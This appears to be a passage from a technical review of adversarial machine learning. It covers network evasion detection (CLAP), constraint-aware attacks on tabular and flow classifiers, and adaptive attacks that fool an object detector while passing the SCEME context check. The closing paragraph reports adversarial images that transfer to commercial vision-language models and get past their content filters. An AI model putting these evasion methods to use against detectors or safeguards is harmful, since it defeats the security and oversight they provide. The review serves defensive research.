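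The paper also divides the strategies by the kind of context they mainly violate:

| Main violation | Number given in the text | CLAP | Without inter-packet context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-packet | 27 | 0.925 | 0.672 |
| Intra-packet | 49 | 0.980 | 0.923 |

The two groups add up to 76, not 73. The figure of 27 inter-packet strategies is probably an error, since the appendix lists only 24, which would bring the total to 73.

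More seriously, Zhu and colleagues counted a strategy as inter-packet if CLAP's ROC-AUC beat the reduced version's by more than 0.15, so the large gap in the first row is partly a result of the definition. The definition also leads to odd classifications. A plain reset has nothing wrong in its headers and is suspicious only because of when it arrives. The text cites it as an inter-packet violation that CLAP detects almost perfectly (0.999), but the appendix lists it as intra-packet because the reduced version detected it nearly as well. Geneva's reset with a bad checksum, the example used to explain why both kinds of context are needed, is also in the intra-packet group, so a single packet provides most of the evidence for it.

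### Finding the altered packet

CLAP can also point to the part of a connection that looks wrong, which helps an analyst investigate an alarm. In 94.6% of the attacked connections, at least one of the five windows with the highest errors contained an altered packet. The figure was 91.0% for the top three windows and 76.8% for the top one.

The 76.8% is much better evidence than the first figure that CLAP can locate an attack, because choosing windows at random would also score high on the first. Connections in the test set average about 14 packets, which form 12 windows. A packet in the middle of such a connection is in three of them, so five windows chosen at random would include it about 84% of the time, while one random window would include it only 25% of the time.

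CLAP processed 2,162 packets a second on one processor core, about 50% more than Kitsune's Python version. At that speed, one core would need more than six and a half hours to process the 51.7 million TCP packets in the full MAWI recording. Zhu and colleagues suggest using CLAP on networks with little traffic or to analyse recordings afterwards, and expect a version written in a faster programming language to process packets more quickly.

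### Weak cases and missing payloads

Two strategies were particularly hard for CLAP to detect. The first puts data in the opening SYN packet, and CLAP's ROC-AUC against it was 0.782. TCP permits data there, so the packet is unusual but breaks no rule.

The second attack uses a low time-to-live, a header field that limits how many routers a packet may pass before the network discards it. An attacker can therefore send a packet that reaches the inspection device but not the server. In one version of this attack, the ROC-AUC was 0.851. A low value is normal for a packet from a distant sender and is suspicious only when compared with the other packets of the same connection. The text calls both cases intra-packet violations and suggests that the changes were too small for the autoencoder to detect. The appendix lists both as inter-packet, which fits the time-to-live attack better.

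CLAP ignores payloads. Zhu and colleagues left out the 7 of 80 known strategies that manipulate payloads, partly because the MAWI recordings contain none and partly because normal payloads vary too much to learn easily.

The seven strategies may matter more than their number suggests, because one important kind of evasion depends on payloads. Two packets can cover the same stretch of the data stream with different contents, and the standards for TCP and IPv4 don't specify which copy the receiver should keep. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, tested three widely used intrusion detectors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, and found that all three still sometimes assemble such data differently from the computers they protect. The headers show that the packets overlap, but ordinary retransmissions overlap too. Telling them apart requires comparing the contents,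 which CLAP never receives. Snort and Suricata let the operator specify how each protected computer assembles data, which removes the mismatch as long as the settings are up to date.

The experiments also didn't include an adaptive attack, although Zhu and colleagues argue that CLAP's two-stage design would make one extremely difficult.

### Rare attacks among many connections

Whether an equal error rate of 6.1% is low enough in practice depends on how common attacks are. If 100 out of a million connections contain an evasion attack, a detector operating at that rate would catch about 94 of them and falsely flag about 61,000 of the other connections.

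| | Attacks | Benign connections |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | about 94 | about 61,000 |
| Not flagged | about 6 | about 938,900 |

Only about one alarm in 650 is real. The exact figures would differ in practice, because 0.061 is an average over strategies and a deployed check would need one threshold for all of them. A sensible operator would also choose a stricter threshold, which would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Even if the check still caught 94 attacks, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. The test set is too small to measure a rate that low, since one false alarm among its 6,424 benign connections is already 0.016%.

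Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, demonstrate the same problem on real traffic. They tried to detect connections that use obfs4, a method of disguising traffic to the anonymity network Tor, among more than 54 million ordinary connections from a university network. If there are $\lambda$ benign connections for every one the check should catch, the share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

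$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \lambda \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. One existing type of classifier caught 98% of the disguised connections and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Its precision was 97% when half of the connections were disguised and 3% when one in a thousand was. For CLAP in the example above, $\lambda$ is 9,999 and the precision is about 0.15%.

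These classifiers also wrongly flagged benign traffic on rarely used ports at 1.7 to 4.3 times their overall false positive rates. CLAP may likewise flag unusual but harmless software because it learned from a small sample of benign traffic.

Wails and colleagues improved precision by judging servers instead of single connections. A server that helps people reach Tor receives many disguised connections, so a check can count how often it flags connections to that server. If the errors are independent, the number of connections needed for an error probability of at most $\alpha$ is

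$$m \ge \frac{\ln(4/\alpha^2)}{(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})^2}.$$

In the researchers' tests with a neural network, false alarms nearly disappeared after at most 38 connections per server, and the method still found all 15 disguised servers that they ran.

The formula also gives 38 connections for CLAP's equal error rate and a target of one error in a million. But pooling suits CLAP's problem less well, because an attacker may need only one successful connection and can send many innocent ones from the same computer. The errors also may not be independent. If a harmless computer has an unusual TCP implementation, CLAP might flag it every time, and more connections would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

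### Packet sequences since CLAP

Recent systems that learn from packet sequences mostly look for attacks in general, not for attempts to evade an inspection device. TCP and IP headers are useful partly because they stay readable when TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the payload.

The closest in idea is Sharma (2026), in *PLM-NIDS*, which treats a connection as a text, much as SCENE-BERT treats a list of objects. It turns each packet into nine words that record such things as its direction, length, timing and main TCP flag. A language model trained on benign traffic then predicts each word from those before it. The anomaly score is the perplexity,

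$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

which is high when the $T$ words of a connection are hard to predict. The vocabulary has no word for a bad checksum or for a sequence number, so the false reset would look like any other reset. Only its position in the connection could give it away.

Sharma reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.93 without using attack labels in training. However, 83.3% of the test connections are labelled as attacks, so random scores would reach about 0.83. The labels are also unreliable. The data cover five days, and Sharma labelled every connection from the last four as an attack, although the paper's summary puts the share of attacks on those days between 1.7% and 68%. The test therefore partly measures whether the model can tell Monday's traffic from traffic on the other four days.

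*Self-Supervised Transformer-based Contrastive Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) presents a model that also learns directly from sequences of packets. It reports a ROC-AUC up to 3% higher than other methods when the training and test data come from the same dataset, and up to 20% higher when they come from different datasets. The second result matters more for a check that has to work on a network it was not trained on.

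Chen and Jia (2025), in *Network evasion detection with Bi-LSTM model*, do address evasion, using features from individual packets and from pairs of consecutive packets. Their model is trained on labelled examples of eight known techniques and classifies them correctly 96.1% of the time on average. The results include no benign traffic category, so this figure measures how well the model distinguishes the techniques from one another, not its false positive rate. The paper cites nothing published after 2016, which suggests that the research is older than CLAP even though it was published later.

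## Rules between features in network flow records and tables

CLAP examines individual packets, but many intrusion detectors receive only a flow record for each connection, a summary that lists figures such as the number of packets, the total bytes and the mean packet size. A flow record is one row of a table, like a loan application. In both, domain constraints link some of the columns.

### Why image attacks produce impossible records

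Any combination of pixel values from 0 to 255 is still an image, so an image attack can change each value separately. A flow record doesn't allow this, because the mean packet size must equal the total bytes divided by the number of packets. The figures below are invented.

| Record | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Packets × mean | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | yes |
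| Mean raised alone | 10 | 5,000 | 600 | 6,000 | no |
| Bytes and mean raised | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 6,000 | yes |

If the detector associates larger packets with benign traffic, both altered records might fool it. The rule catches only the record in which only the mean changed.

Loan applications have similar rules. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the formula that links the instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $T$:

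$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 12 months has a monthly instalment of 888.49. If an attacker lowers the instalment to make the applicant look safer but leaves everything else unchanged, the record no longer matches any loan a lender could issue.

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) apply Carlini and Wagner's image attack to a record about an internet domain. One computer had contacted the domain 15 times, so the total and the average per computer were both 15. The attack changed the total to 233.56 and the average to 59.94, although the two must be equal with only one computer. The corrected values in the paper still include 233.56 connections, which is not a whole number, so a record can satisfy all the written rules and still break one that nobody thought of.

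### Where the rules come from

Experts can write the rules by hand. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues provide a small language for this. Its rules compare sums, products and ratios of features, and can join conditions with "and" or "or". For example, a rule can require that a hostname be no longer than the web address that contains it. They wrote 10 such rules for loans and 360 for a set of botnet records (a botnet is a group of hijacked computers).

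Expert rules aren't always exact. One of the botnet rules limits packets to 1,500 bytes, the usual limit on Ethernet, but some networks allow larger packets. Even the rule about the mean needs a small tolerance if the software rounds its figures.

The alternative is to learn rules from data. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) start with every possible rule of a certain form and delete each one that a collected record breaks. For example, the rule that SSH (a remote login service) always runs over the protocol UDP is deleted at the first record of an SSH connection over TCP, while the rule that SSH always runs over TCP stays because no record contradicts it.

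This method left 5,330 rules for a set of network connections and 1,995 for a set of phishing websites. Some rules match the written standards, but others only describe patterns in the data. One rule reflects how a certain kind of scanning attack spreads its failed connections over many computers.

To test how well the rules generalise, Sheatsley and colleagues learned them from the training records alone and applied them to unaltered test records. About 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the phishing records broke at least one rule. Some of those network records are ordinary attacks, so the rate for benign traffic may differ. But 1.7% is far above the false-alarm rate of about 0.01% that CLAP would have needed for half of its alarms to be real in the example of a million connections. Learned rules resemble learned context more than the exact rules of a protocol, even though they give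 a yes-or-no answer.

The learner can also be too strict, accepting only the records it has already seen if it considers sufficiently detailed rules. Sheatsley and colleagues used its most permissive form, which gives the attacker the most freedom. The number of possible rules also grows exponentially with the number of features, so they reduced the network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

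### Rejecting or repairing a record

A defender can either reject or repair a record that breaks a rule. Repairing the invented record means recalculating the mean from the bytes and packets, which changes 600 back to 500 and undoes the attack.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured how often attacks break the rules. When they altered records with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step relative of the Fast Gradient Sign Method, up to 82% of the altered records broke at least one learned rule. Then, acting as the attacker, they used a solver to make the records valid by changing up to a fifth of the features. After these changes, the classifier's accuracy on the phishing data recovered by 34%.

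The researchers counted a record as correctly classified if the solver could not make it valid. The solver failed on about 40% of the PGD records on the phishing data, so rejected records probably account for much of the recovery. The 34% is for an attack that applies the rules only at the end. The researchers' own attack changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

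The defender's monitoring software, not the person sending the packets, calculates the mean packet size in a flow record, so the mean always agrees with the total. A check on that rule could expose an attacker who tampers with the logs or submits the row directly, but it would never flag altered traffic. For flow records, the rules are therefore mainly useful for identifying which published attacks are possible.

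### Attacks that obey the rules

Running an attack first and then repairing its output to make it valid usually fails. When Chernikova and Oprea repaired the output of Carlini and Wagner's attack, only 2 of 412 records still fooled the classifier, which is 0.5%, although the paper gives it as 0.005%. The repair changes the record without regard to the classifier, so it can easily undo the change that fooled it.

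Chernikova and Oprea's attack, FENCE, keeps the record valid throughout. At each step it finds the feature whose change would help the attack most. If other features depend on that one, FENCE changes one member of the group, such as the number of packets, and recalculates the rest. If the total change is too large, it halves the step until the record is within the limit.

FENCE succeeded on 99% of the botnet records by only adding traffic, and in one example 12 extra connections were enough. It succeeded on 98.3% of the malicious domains. A version that chose features at random but still obeyed the rules succeeded on 91.7%, so valid adversarial records must have been easy to find for that classifier.

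The attacker did not always need full access to the model. Records generated with FENCE to fool one neural network also fooled other kinds of model trained for the same task in 40% to 98% of cases.

Another method is to add a penalty for broken rules to the quantity the attack maximises:

$$\ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x+\delta,\, \omega_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the classifier $h$, $\delta$ is the change to the record $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and each $\omega_i$ is a rule. If a rule requires two quantities to be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. The invented record with only its mean raised has a penalty of $|600 - 5000/10| = 100$, and the one with both values raised has a penalty of zero. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues built this penalty into an attack called C-PGD.

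They also designed MoEvA2, which searches without gradients. It starts with many copies of the original, valid record, then combines and randomly alters them. It keeps the versions that come closest to meeting three goals: fooling the classifier, changing the record little, and obeying the rules. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters.

The table shows the results on two neural networks, as a percentage of the records attacked.

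| Data and attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loans** | | | |
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| PGD, then repair | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD (penalty) | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| MoEvA2 (search) | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| **Botnet traffic** | | | |
| PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then repair | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD (penalty) | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 (search) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

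On botnet traffic, PGD fooled the classifier every time, but with records that could not exist. Repairing the records made them all valid, but none then fooled the classifier. The penalty did not help, probably because 360 rules pull the record in conflicting directions. MoEvA2's complete success shows that valid adversarial records existed and that the earlier attacks missed them.

MoEvA2 did less well against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It succeeded on 41.51% of loans and 5.41% of botnet records. Even when validity was ignored, only 7.62% of its botnet records fooled the forest, so most of that resistance seems to come from the forest itself rather than the rules.

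### Combining gradients with search

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces CAPGD, an improved version of the gradient method. After every step, CAPGD enforces equations by recalculating one feature from the others, as when the bytes and mean change together in the invented record. It also adjusts its step size and tries two starting points, so repair is only one reason it does better. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first because it is fast, then uses MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD fails.

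*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) then used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets. It counts an invalid record as a failed attack because a monitoring system could reject it. The table shows the percentage of bad loans and botnet records that five kinds of neural network still classified correctly. Adversarial training means training the network on attacked records as well as ordinary ones.

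| Network | Loans, no attack | Loans, CAA | Loans, CAA after adversarial training | Botnet, no attack | Botnet, CAA | Botnet, CAA after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 70.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 94.0 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 12.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

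The same 360 rules apply to every classifier in the botnet columns, yet without adversarial training, accuracy under attack ranges from 95.3% to zero, so the rules evidently do not determine how safe a classifier is. Some of the good results also depended on how long the attack ran. With ten times as many search steps, accuracy on botnet records fell to zero for RLN and VIME, while TabTransformer and STG remained resistant.

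Adversarial training helped several networks a great deal but ruined others. TabNet, for example, classified almost no bad loans or botnet records correctly after adversarial training, even without an attack. In Chernikova and Oprea's tests on malicious domains, adversarial training cut the FENCE attack's success rate to 16.5%.

TabularBench also compared CAA with attacks that ignore the rules. For neural networks with ordinary training, resistance to one kind of attack did not predict resistance to the other. A test that ignores the rules exaggerates the danger if it counts impossible records as successes, as with PGD on botnet traffic. Counting them as failures may make a weak classifier look safe, because the attack never found the valid records that would have fooled it.

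A defender can also invent extra rules. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues added features that record whether exactly one of two important values is above its average, and required each new feature to match those values. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on loans and from 100% to zero on botnet records, even though the attacker knew the new rules. But a search designed to recalculate the new features after every change might succeed more often. TabularBench, which shares several authors with that work, tests only defences based on adversarial training, which it describes as the only reliable ones.

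### From a valid record to a real connection

An attacker with a record that obeys every rule must still produce traffic that matches it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the real objects those vectors represent. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. An attack on the vector produces a new vector $x'$, and the attacker then needs an object $z'$ for which $\varphi(z')$ is close to $x'$.

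There is usually no formula for this reverse step. Ten packets of 500 bytes give the same total and mean as five of 400 and five of 600, so one record can match many connections. Other records match none. Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for an attack on a real object:

- The attacker must be able to make the change. For example, a sender can add packets but may not be able to remove those the attack needs.
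- The object must still do its job, so malware must still run.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive processing that involves no machine learning, such as a filter that removes unused code.

A record can obey the written rules and still be useless or impractical for an attacker. An attacker could cut the invented connection to 1,000 bytes with a mean of 100 and obey the rule, but the connection might no longer carry the stolen data. In one of FENCE's successful records, a domain's registration age rose from 349 to 3,616. If those figures are in days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and say that FENCE can treat the age as fixed.

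Changing the real object also has side effects. Larger packets raise the mean packet size, but also the total bytes and perhaps the duration of the connection, and these changes may make the record look more suspicious. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) uses these side effects to explain why success rates measured on feature vectors are systematically higher than those an attacker could achieve in practice.

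Real attacks are still possible despite this difficulty. Pierazzi and colleagues worked with 170,000 Android apps and automatically altered malicious ones, taking minutes per app, until they evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it. They also found that limiting the size of the change to the feature vector matters less for real objects, because an app can change in many ways and still work.

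### Evidence from network traffic

FENCE used recorded traffic from a university network, but it output connection records, and Chernikova and Oprea did not report sending the connections. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes earlier attacks that altered the traffic itself. Some changed the timing of packets and inserted extra ones to evade a learned detector. None of these required knowing the model, but one required knowing how the detector calculates its features. Those that did not query the detector still needed training data that resembled the victim's network.

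That last requirement may be very hard for an outsider to meet. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises studies that assume access to the training data or unlimited queries to the detector, and notes that many also ignore the dependencies between features.

Several recent papers acknowledge this gap in their own tests. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applied five attacks without enforcing any rules and warns that some of the resulting records could not come from a real flow. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moved attack records towards the average benign record and kept them within plausible limits, but says this does not guarantee that the connection is possible. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) describes its results as a weakness of the model, not as proof that an attacker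 could generate the traffic.

Other work tries to build the dependencies between features into the attack. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) penalises changes that break the rules and can learn those rules from data. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a single change that works on many records, and recalculates the dependent features each time.

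*NetDiffuser* (2026) separates features that depend on others from features it treats as relatively independent. It places the smallest packet size in each direction in the second group and describes it as independent of the overall mean. This is only approximately true, because the two minimums cannot both be larger than the mean of all packets. An attack that changed the minimums freely could still produce an impossible record.

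### What a rule leaves open

The invented record has three features and one equation, so an attacker can choose two of the values freely. A rule that only sets a limit, such as a maximum packet size, leaves more freedom because it narrows a feature's range without fixing its value. More rules leave fewer valid records, and Sheatsley and colleagues found that sometimes only small, separate regions of valid records remained around the original. Searching those regions takes more effort, but as MoEvA2's results show, 360 rules may still leave an adversarial record for every attack.

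A connection with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 600 bytes is arithmetically consistent whether an attacker or a legitimate user sent it. The defender therefore has to check whether those values are usual for that service and that computer, which requires learned context.

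## Attacks that optimise against the classifier and the check together

Li and colleagues tested SCEME only with attacks computed on Faster R-CNN. An attacker who knows about the check can also add its anomaly score to the quantity the attack minimises, much as C-PGD adds a penalty for each broken rule. *ADC* presents such an attack, which fooled the detector and passed SCEME's check in most attempts. Several of the researchers had helped to build SCEME.

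### Two goals in one formula

The attacker starts with a photograph $x$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the detector output a chosen list of labels $c^*$ while every region keeps a low reconstruction error $e_i$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta,\, c^*) + \alpha \sum_i e_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 10.$$

The first term is the classification loss, which shrinks as the detector's labels approach $c^*$, the list containing the false label for the target and the correct label for everything else. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two goals. The limit allows each pixel value to change by at most 10.

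The second term covers every region because, in these tests, a single region above the threshold flags the whole image. Li and colleagues found that altering a horse could disrupt the profile of the person beside it, so an attacker cannot repair only the target's profile.

According to *ADC*, two features of SCEME make this problem impossible to solve directly. First, SCEME uses whichever autoencoder matches the predicted label. While the attack is still turning "car" into "TV monitor", the second term switches from one autoencoder to another, and a change that lowers one autoencoder's error may not lower the other's. Second, the autoencoders are separate from the detector. An attack normally follows the gradient of the loss from the output back to the pixels, and here that path seems to break between the autoencoders and the detector.

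### Three steps instead of one

The researchers therefore looked for an approximate solution in three steps:

1. Fool the detector. The attack runs ten rounds of the multi-step Fast Gradient Sign Method, each of which changes a pixel value by at most 1. It ignores the check.
2. Find a nearby context profile that scores as benign. The labels are now fixed, so the attacker knows which autoencoder will examine each region. The attack changes the numbers in the profiles directly, by at most 0.1 each, to lower the reconstruction error. It does not touch the image.
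3. Alter the image to produce both. The attack changes the pixels so that the real profiles move towards those from step 2, and includes the classification loss so that the false label survives.

Steps 2 and 3 took one round each. In the invented example below, each profile has only two numbers and SCEME's threshold is 0.15. The autoencoder for "TV monitor" rebuilds all three profiles as (0.52, 0.73), and the error is the sum of the differences between a profile's two numbers and their rebuilt values.

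| Stage (invented figures) | Profile | Reconstruction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1, the detector reports a TV monitor | (0.40, 0.85) | 0.24 | flagged |
| Step 2, the profile the attacker wants | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.04 | would pass |
| After step 3, the profile the altered image produces | (0.47, 0.78) | 0.10 | passes |

The altered image doesn't produce exactly the profile the attacker wanted, but it comes close enough.

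The detour through a target profile also gets round the gap between the networks. Let $f(x)$ be the profile that an image produces and $e(f)$ its reconstruction error. Suppose step 2 moves the profile a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of the error, to $f^* = f - \eta \nabla_f e$. If step 3 then minimises the squared distance $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x) - f^*\|^2$, its gradient with respect to the pixels begins as

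$$J^\top (f - f^*) = \eta\, J^\top \nabla_f e,$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every number in the profile with respect to every pixel. By the chain rule, $J^\top \nabla_f e$ is the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the pixels, which is what the gap appeared to block. An attacker who can compute derivatives inside each network can therefore combine them, even if the defender runs the networks separately.

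### Results with full knowledge of the system

The white-box attacker knows the parameters of both the detector and the check. The researchers set the threshold so that SCEME wrongly flagged 10% of benign images. The bypass rate counts only attacks that fooled the detector, so multiplying it by the fooling rate gives the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and bypassed the check. All figures are percentages, and the ordinary attack uses only step 1.

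| Data and attack | Ordinary: fools | Ordinary: bypasses | Ordinary: both | Adaptive: fools | Adaptive: bypasses | Adaptive: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC** | | | | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 97.02 | 19.92 | 19.3 | 88.63 | 90.51 | 80.2 |
| Hiding | 98.57 | 30.14 | 29.7 | 98.57 | 87.20 | 86.0 |
| Appearing | 90.51 | 43.62 | 39.5 | 68.20 | 96.39 | 65.7 |
| **COCO** | | | | | | |
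| Miscategorisation | 93.07 | 11.89 | 11.1 | 86.90 | 83.67 | 72.7 |
| Hiding | 97.27 | 11.19 | 10.9 | 90.82 | 75.52 | 68.6 |
| Appearing | 78.13 | 19.35 | 15.1 | 66.36 | 86.08 | 57.1 |

For miscategorisation, joint success rises from about 19% to 80% on PASCAL VOC and from about 11% to 73% on COCO. Judging by the published settings, the improvement comes from one extra round of changes to the image, which alters each pixel value by at most 1.

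On PASCAL VOC, the check became useless against miscategorisation because it flagged successful adaptive attacks no more often than benign images (9.5% compared with 10%). It flagged only 3.6% of the images with a false object. On COCO, it flagged 14% to 24% of successful attacks, depending on the type, so an alarm was still weak evidence of an attack.

The 10% threshold favours the defender, because raising it to reduce false alarms would let more attacks through. *ADC* reports no results for higher thresholds.

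### A false table beside a false TV monitor

The attack creates a context that suits the false label. In one example, it made the detector label a car as a TV monitor, as the researchers intended, and also report a table in the car park. In another, the detector labelled a car as a bicycle and reported a person on top of it.

The attacker had not asked for either object. The list $c^*$ gave the correct label for everything except the car, so the classification loss penalised the table. *ADC* attributes the table to the other goal, since a table makes a TV monitor more plausible. SCEME's design allows this because each region's gate values also depend on the other regions, so the attacker can change the car's gates by altering the car park.

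This explanation is plausible but rests on two pictures. An ordinary attack on the whole image may also disturb other detections, and the researchers did not compare how often false objects appeared when the attack aimed to pass the check and when it did not. A person reading the output would probably still find a TV monitor and a table in a car park strange, but the attack only had to pass the autoencoders, which do not use a person's criteria for a normal profile.

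### What passing the check costs the attacker

The adaptive attack fools the detector less often than the ordinary one in five of the six cases. The largest drop is for appearing attacks on PASCAL VOC, where the fooling rate falls from 90.51% to 68.20%. The successful images raised fewer alarms than benign ones, so the attack may have put more weight than it needed to on lowering anomaly scores and too little on producing the false label. This could explain some of the lower fooling rates.

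An attack that minimises a weighted sum of the classifier and check losses can use up its limited changes making an image look very benign to the check while the classifier still labels it correctly. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem perturbation waste. A single weight may not suit the whole process, since the best value can change as the attack proceeds.

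Their first solution is to work on one goal at a time. At each step, the attack checks whether the classifier already gives the false label. If not, it takes a step towards that label, and otherwise it takes a step to lower the detector's score. This can go back and forth if each step undoes the last, so their second method removes the part of a step that affects the other goal. With $a$ as the gradient of the classification loss and $b$ as the gradient of the detector's score, the attack follows

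$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b.$$

If $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. A small step in this direction still changes the classification loss but leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the second method on four detectors of adversarial images and the first on three of them. The detectors' designers had reported that at most 13% of attacks succeeded when each pixel value could change by at most about 2.5 and the false positive rate was 5%. With the same limit, the best new attack on each detector succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, and raising the limit to 8 increased this to 100% for all four. None of the four detectors checks the objects in a scene, though one examines relationships between neighbouring pixels. The results don't show how much the methods would improve attacks on SCEME, but they suggest that an attacker could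 achieve higher fooling rates than those in *ADC*.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector on these attacks. The attacker changes the image to increase the loss, and the defender changes the detector's parameters to reduce it. Such training depends on the strength of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained on an attack that often fails to find adversarial inputs will not resist a stronger one. Training on attacks also gives up an advantage of context checks, which can learn from benign data alone.

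### Fuller scenes and smaller areas

On COCO, joint success tended to fall as the number of objects rose. *ADC* suggests that with more objects, it is harder to alter the target and keep all the others consistent with it. The attack must also keep more profiles below the threshold, and one failure is enough to flag the image.

The attack is harder when the attacker can alter only the target. In the tests above, the attacker could alter the whole image, whereas someone with a sticker controls only one object. The table gives the percentage of attempts that fooled the detector and passed the check, including the gray-box results discussed below. For appearing attacks, the target is the area of background where the false object should appear.

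| Data and attack | White-box, whole image | White-box, target only | Gray-box, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC** | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 80.2 | 59.2 | 81.3 |
| Hiding | 86.0 | 79.2 | 73.9 |
| Appearing | 65.7 | 32.9 | 65.6 |
| **COCO** | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 72.7 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Hiding | 68.6 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Appearing | 57.1 | 38.6 | 52.0 |

When the attacker could alter only the target, about 59% of miscategorisation attempts succeeded on both datasets. On PASCAL VOC, the success rate dropped mainly because fewer attacks fooled the detector (66.74%, down from 88.63%). Those that did fool it passed the context check about as often as before (88.70%, compared with 90.51%). *ADC* instead attributes the drop to changes to a single object being more likely to violate the context.

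Changing the label should be harder when an attack can alter fewer pixels, whether or not a check is present. The researchers didn't run the ordinary attack under the same restriction, so their results can't separate the two causes. The attacks are also digital, with exact control over every pixel of the target, and a real sticker would probably succeed less often.

Hiding attacks work nearly as well when they can perturb only the target as when they can perturb the whole image. On COCO they did slightly better under this restriction, perhaps because it left the other regions' profiles unchanged.

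### Attacking through a copy of the system

A defender might keep the networks' parameters secret to try to stop the attack. In the gray-box tests, the attacker knew the design of Faster R-CNN and SCEME but didn't have the parameters or the training data. The researchers trained a surrogate, a complete copy of the system, on other photographs, computed the attack on the surrogate, and then tried the attack on the defender's system.

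Secrecy made almost no difference to miscategorisation and appearing attacks on PASCAL VOC, but the success rate of hiding attacks fell from 86.0% to 73.9%. *ADC* describes the COCO results as very similar to the white-box ones, but the fooling rate for miscategorisation fell from 86.90% to 76.25%, which lowers joint success from 72.7% to 63.9%. The bypass rate always stayed within about two points of the white-box figure, so two copies of SCEME evidently learn similar normal profiles.

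This favourable result for the attacker depends on a surrogate that closely copies the defender's system. The two had the same design and categories, and the researchers trained both on photographs from the same collection. They did not test a surrogate with a different detector, or one trained on street scenes when the defender's cameras film a warehouse.

The method had worked before on a simpler defence. MagNet (2017) used autoencoders to check whole images, and its designers claimed protection only against attackers who did not know the autoencoders' parameters. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would pass all of them. They made their autoencoders stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of benign images instead of 0.1%, to allow for differences between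 the two sets. The resulting images also passed MagNet's autoencoders and fooled its classifier in 99% of attempts on handwritten digits and 100% on small photographs.

An attacker may need to know even less about the model that recognises the image. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used publicly available image models to compute changes to images, then tested the altered images on commercial vision-language models whose design they didn't know. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a content filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks transfer because different models share low-level ways of representing images. They did not try to evade a consistency check, so it is unclear whether a forged context profile would transfer between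 systems of different design.

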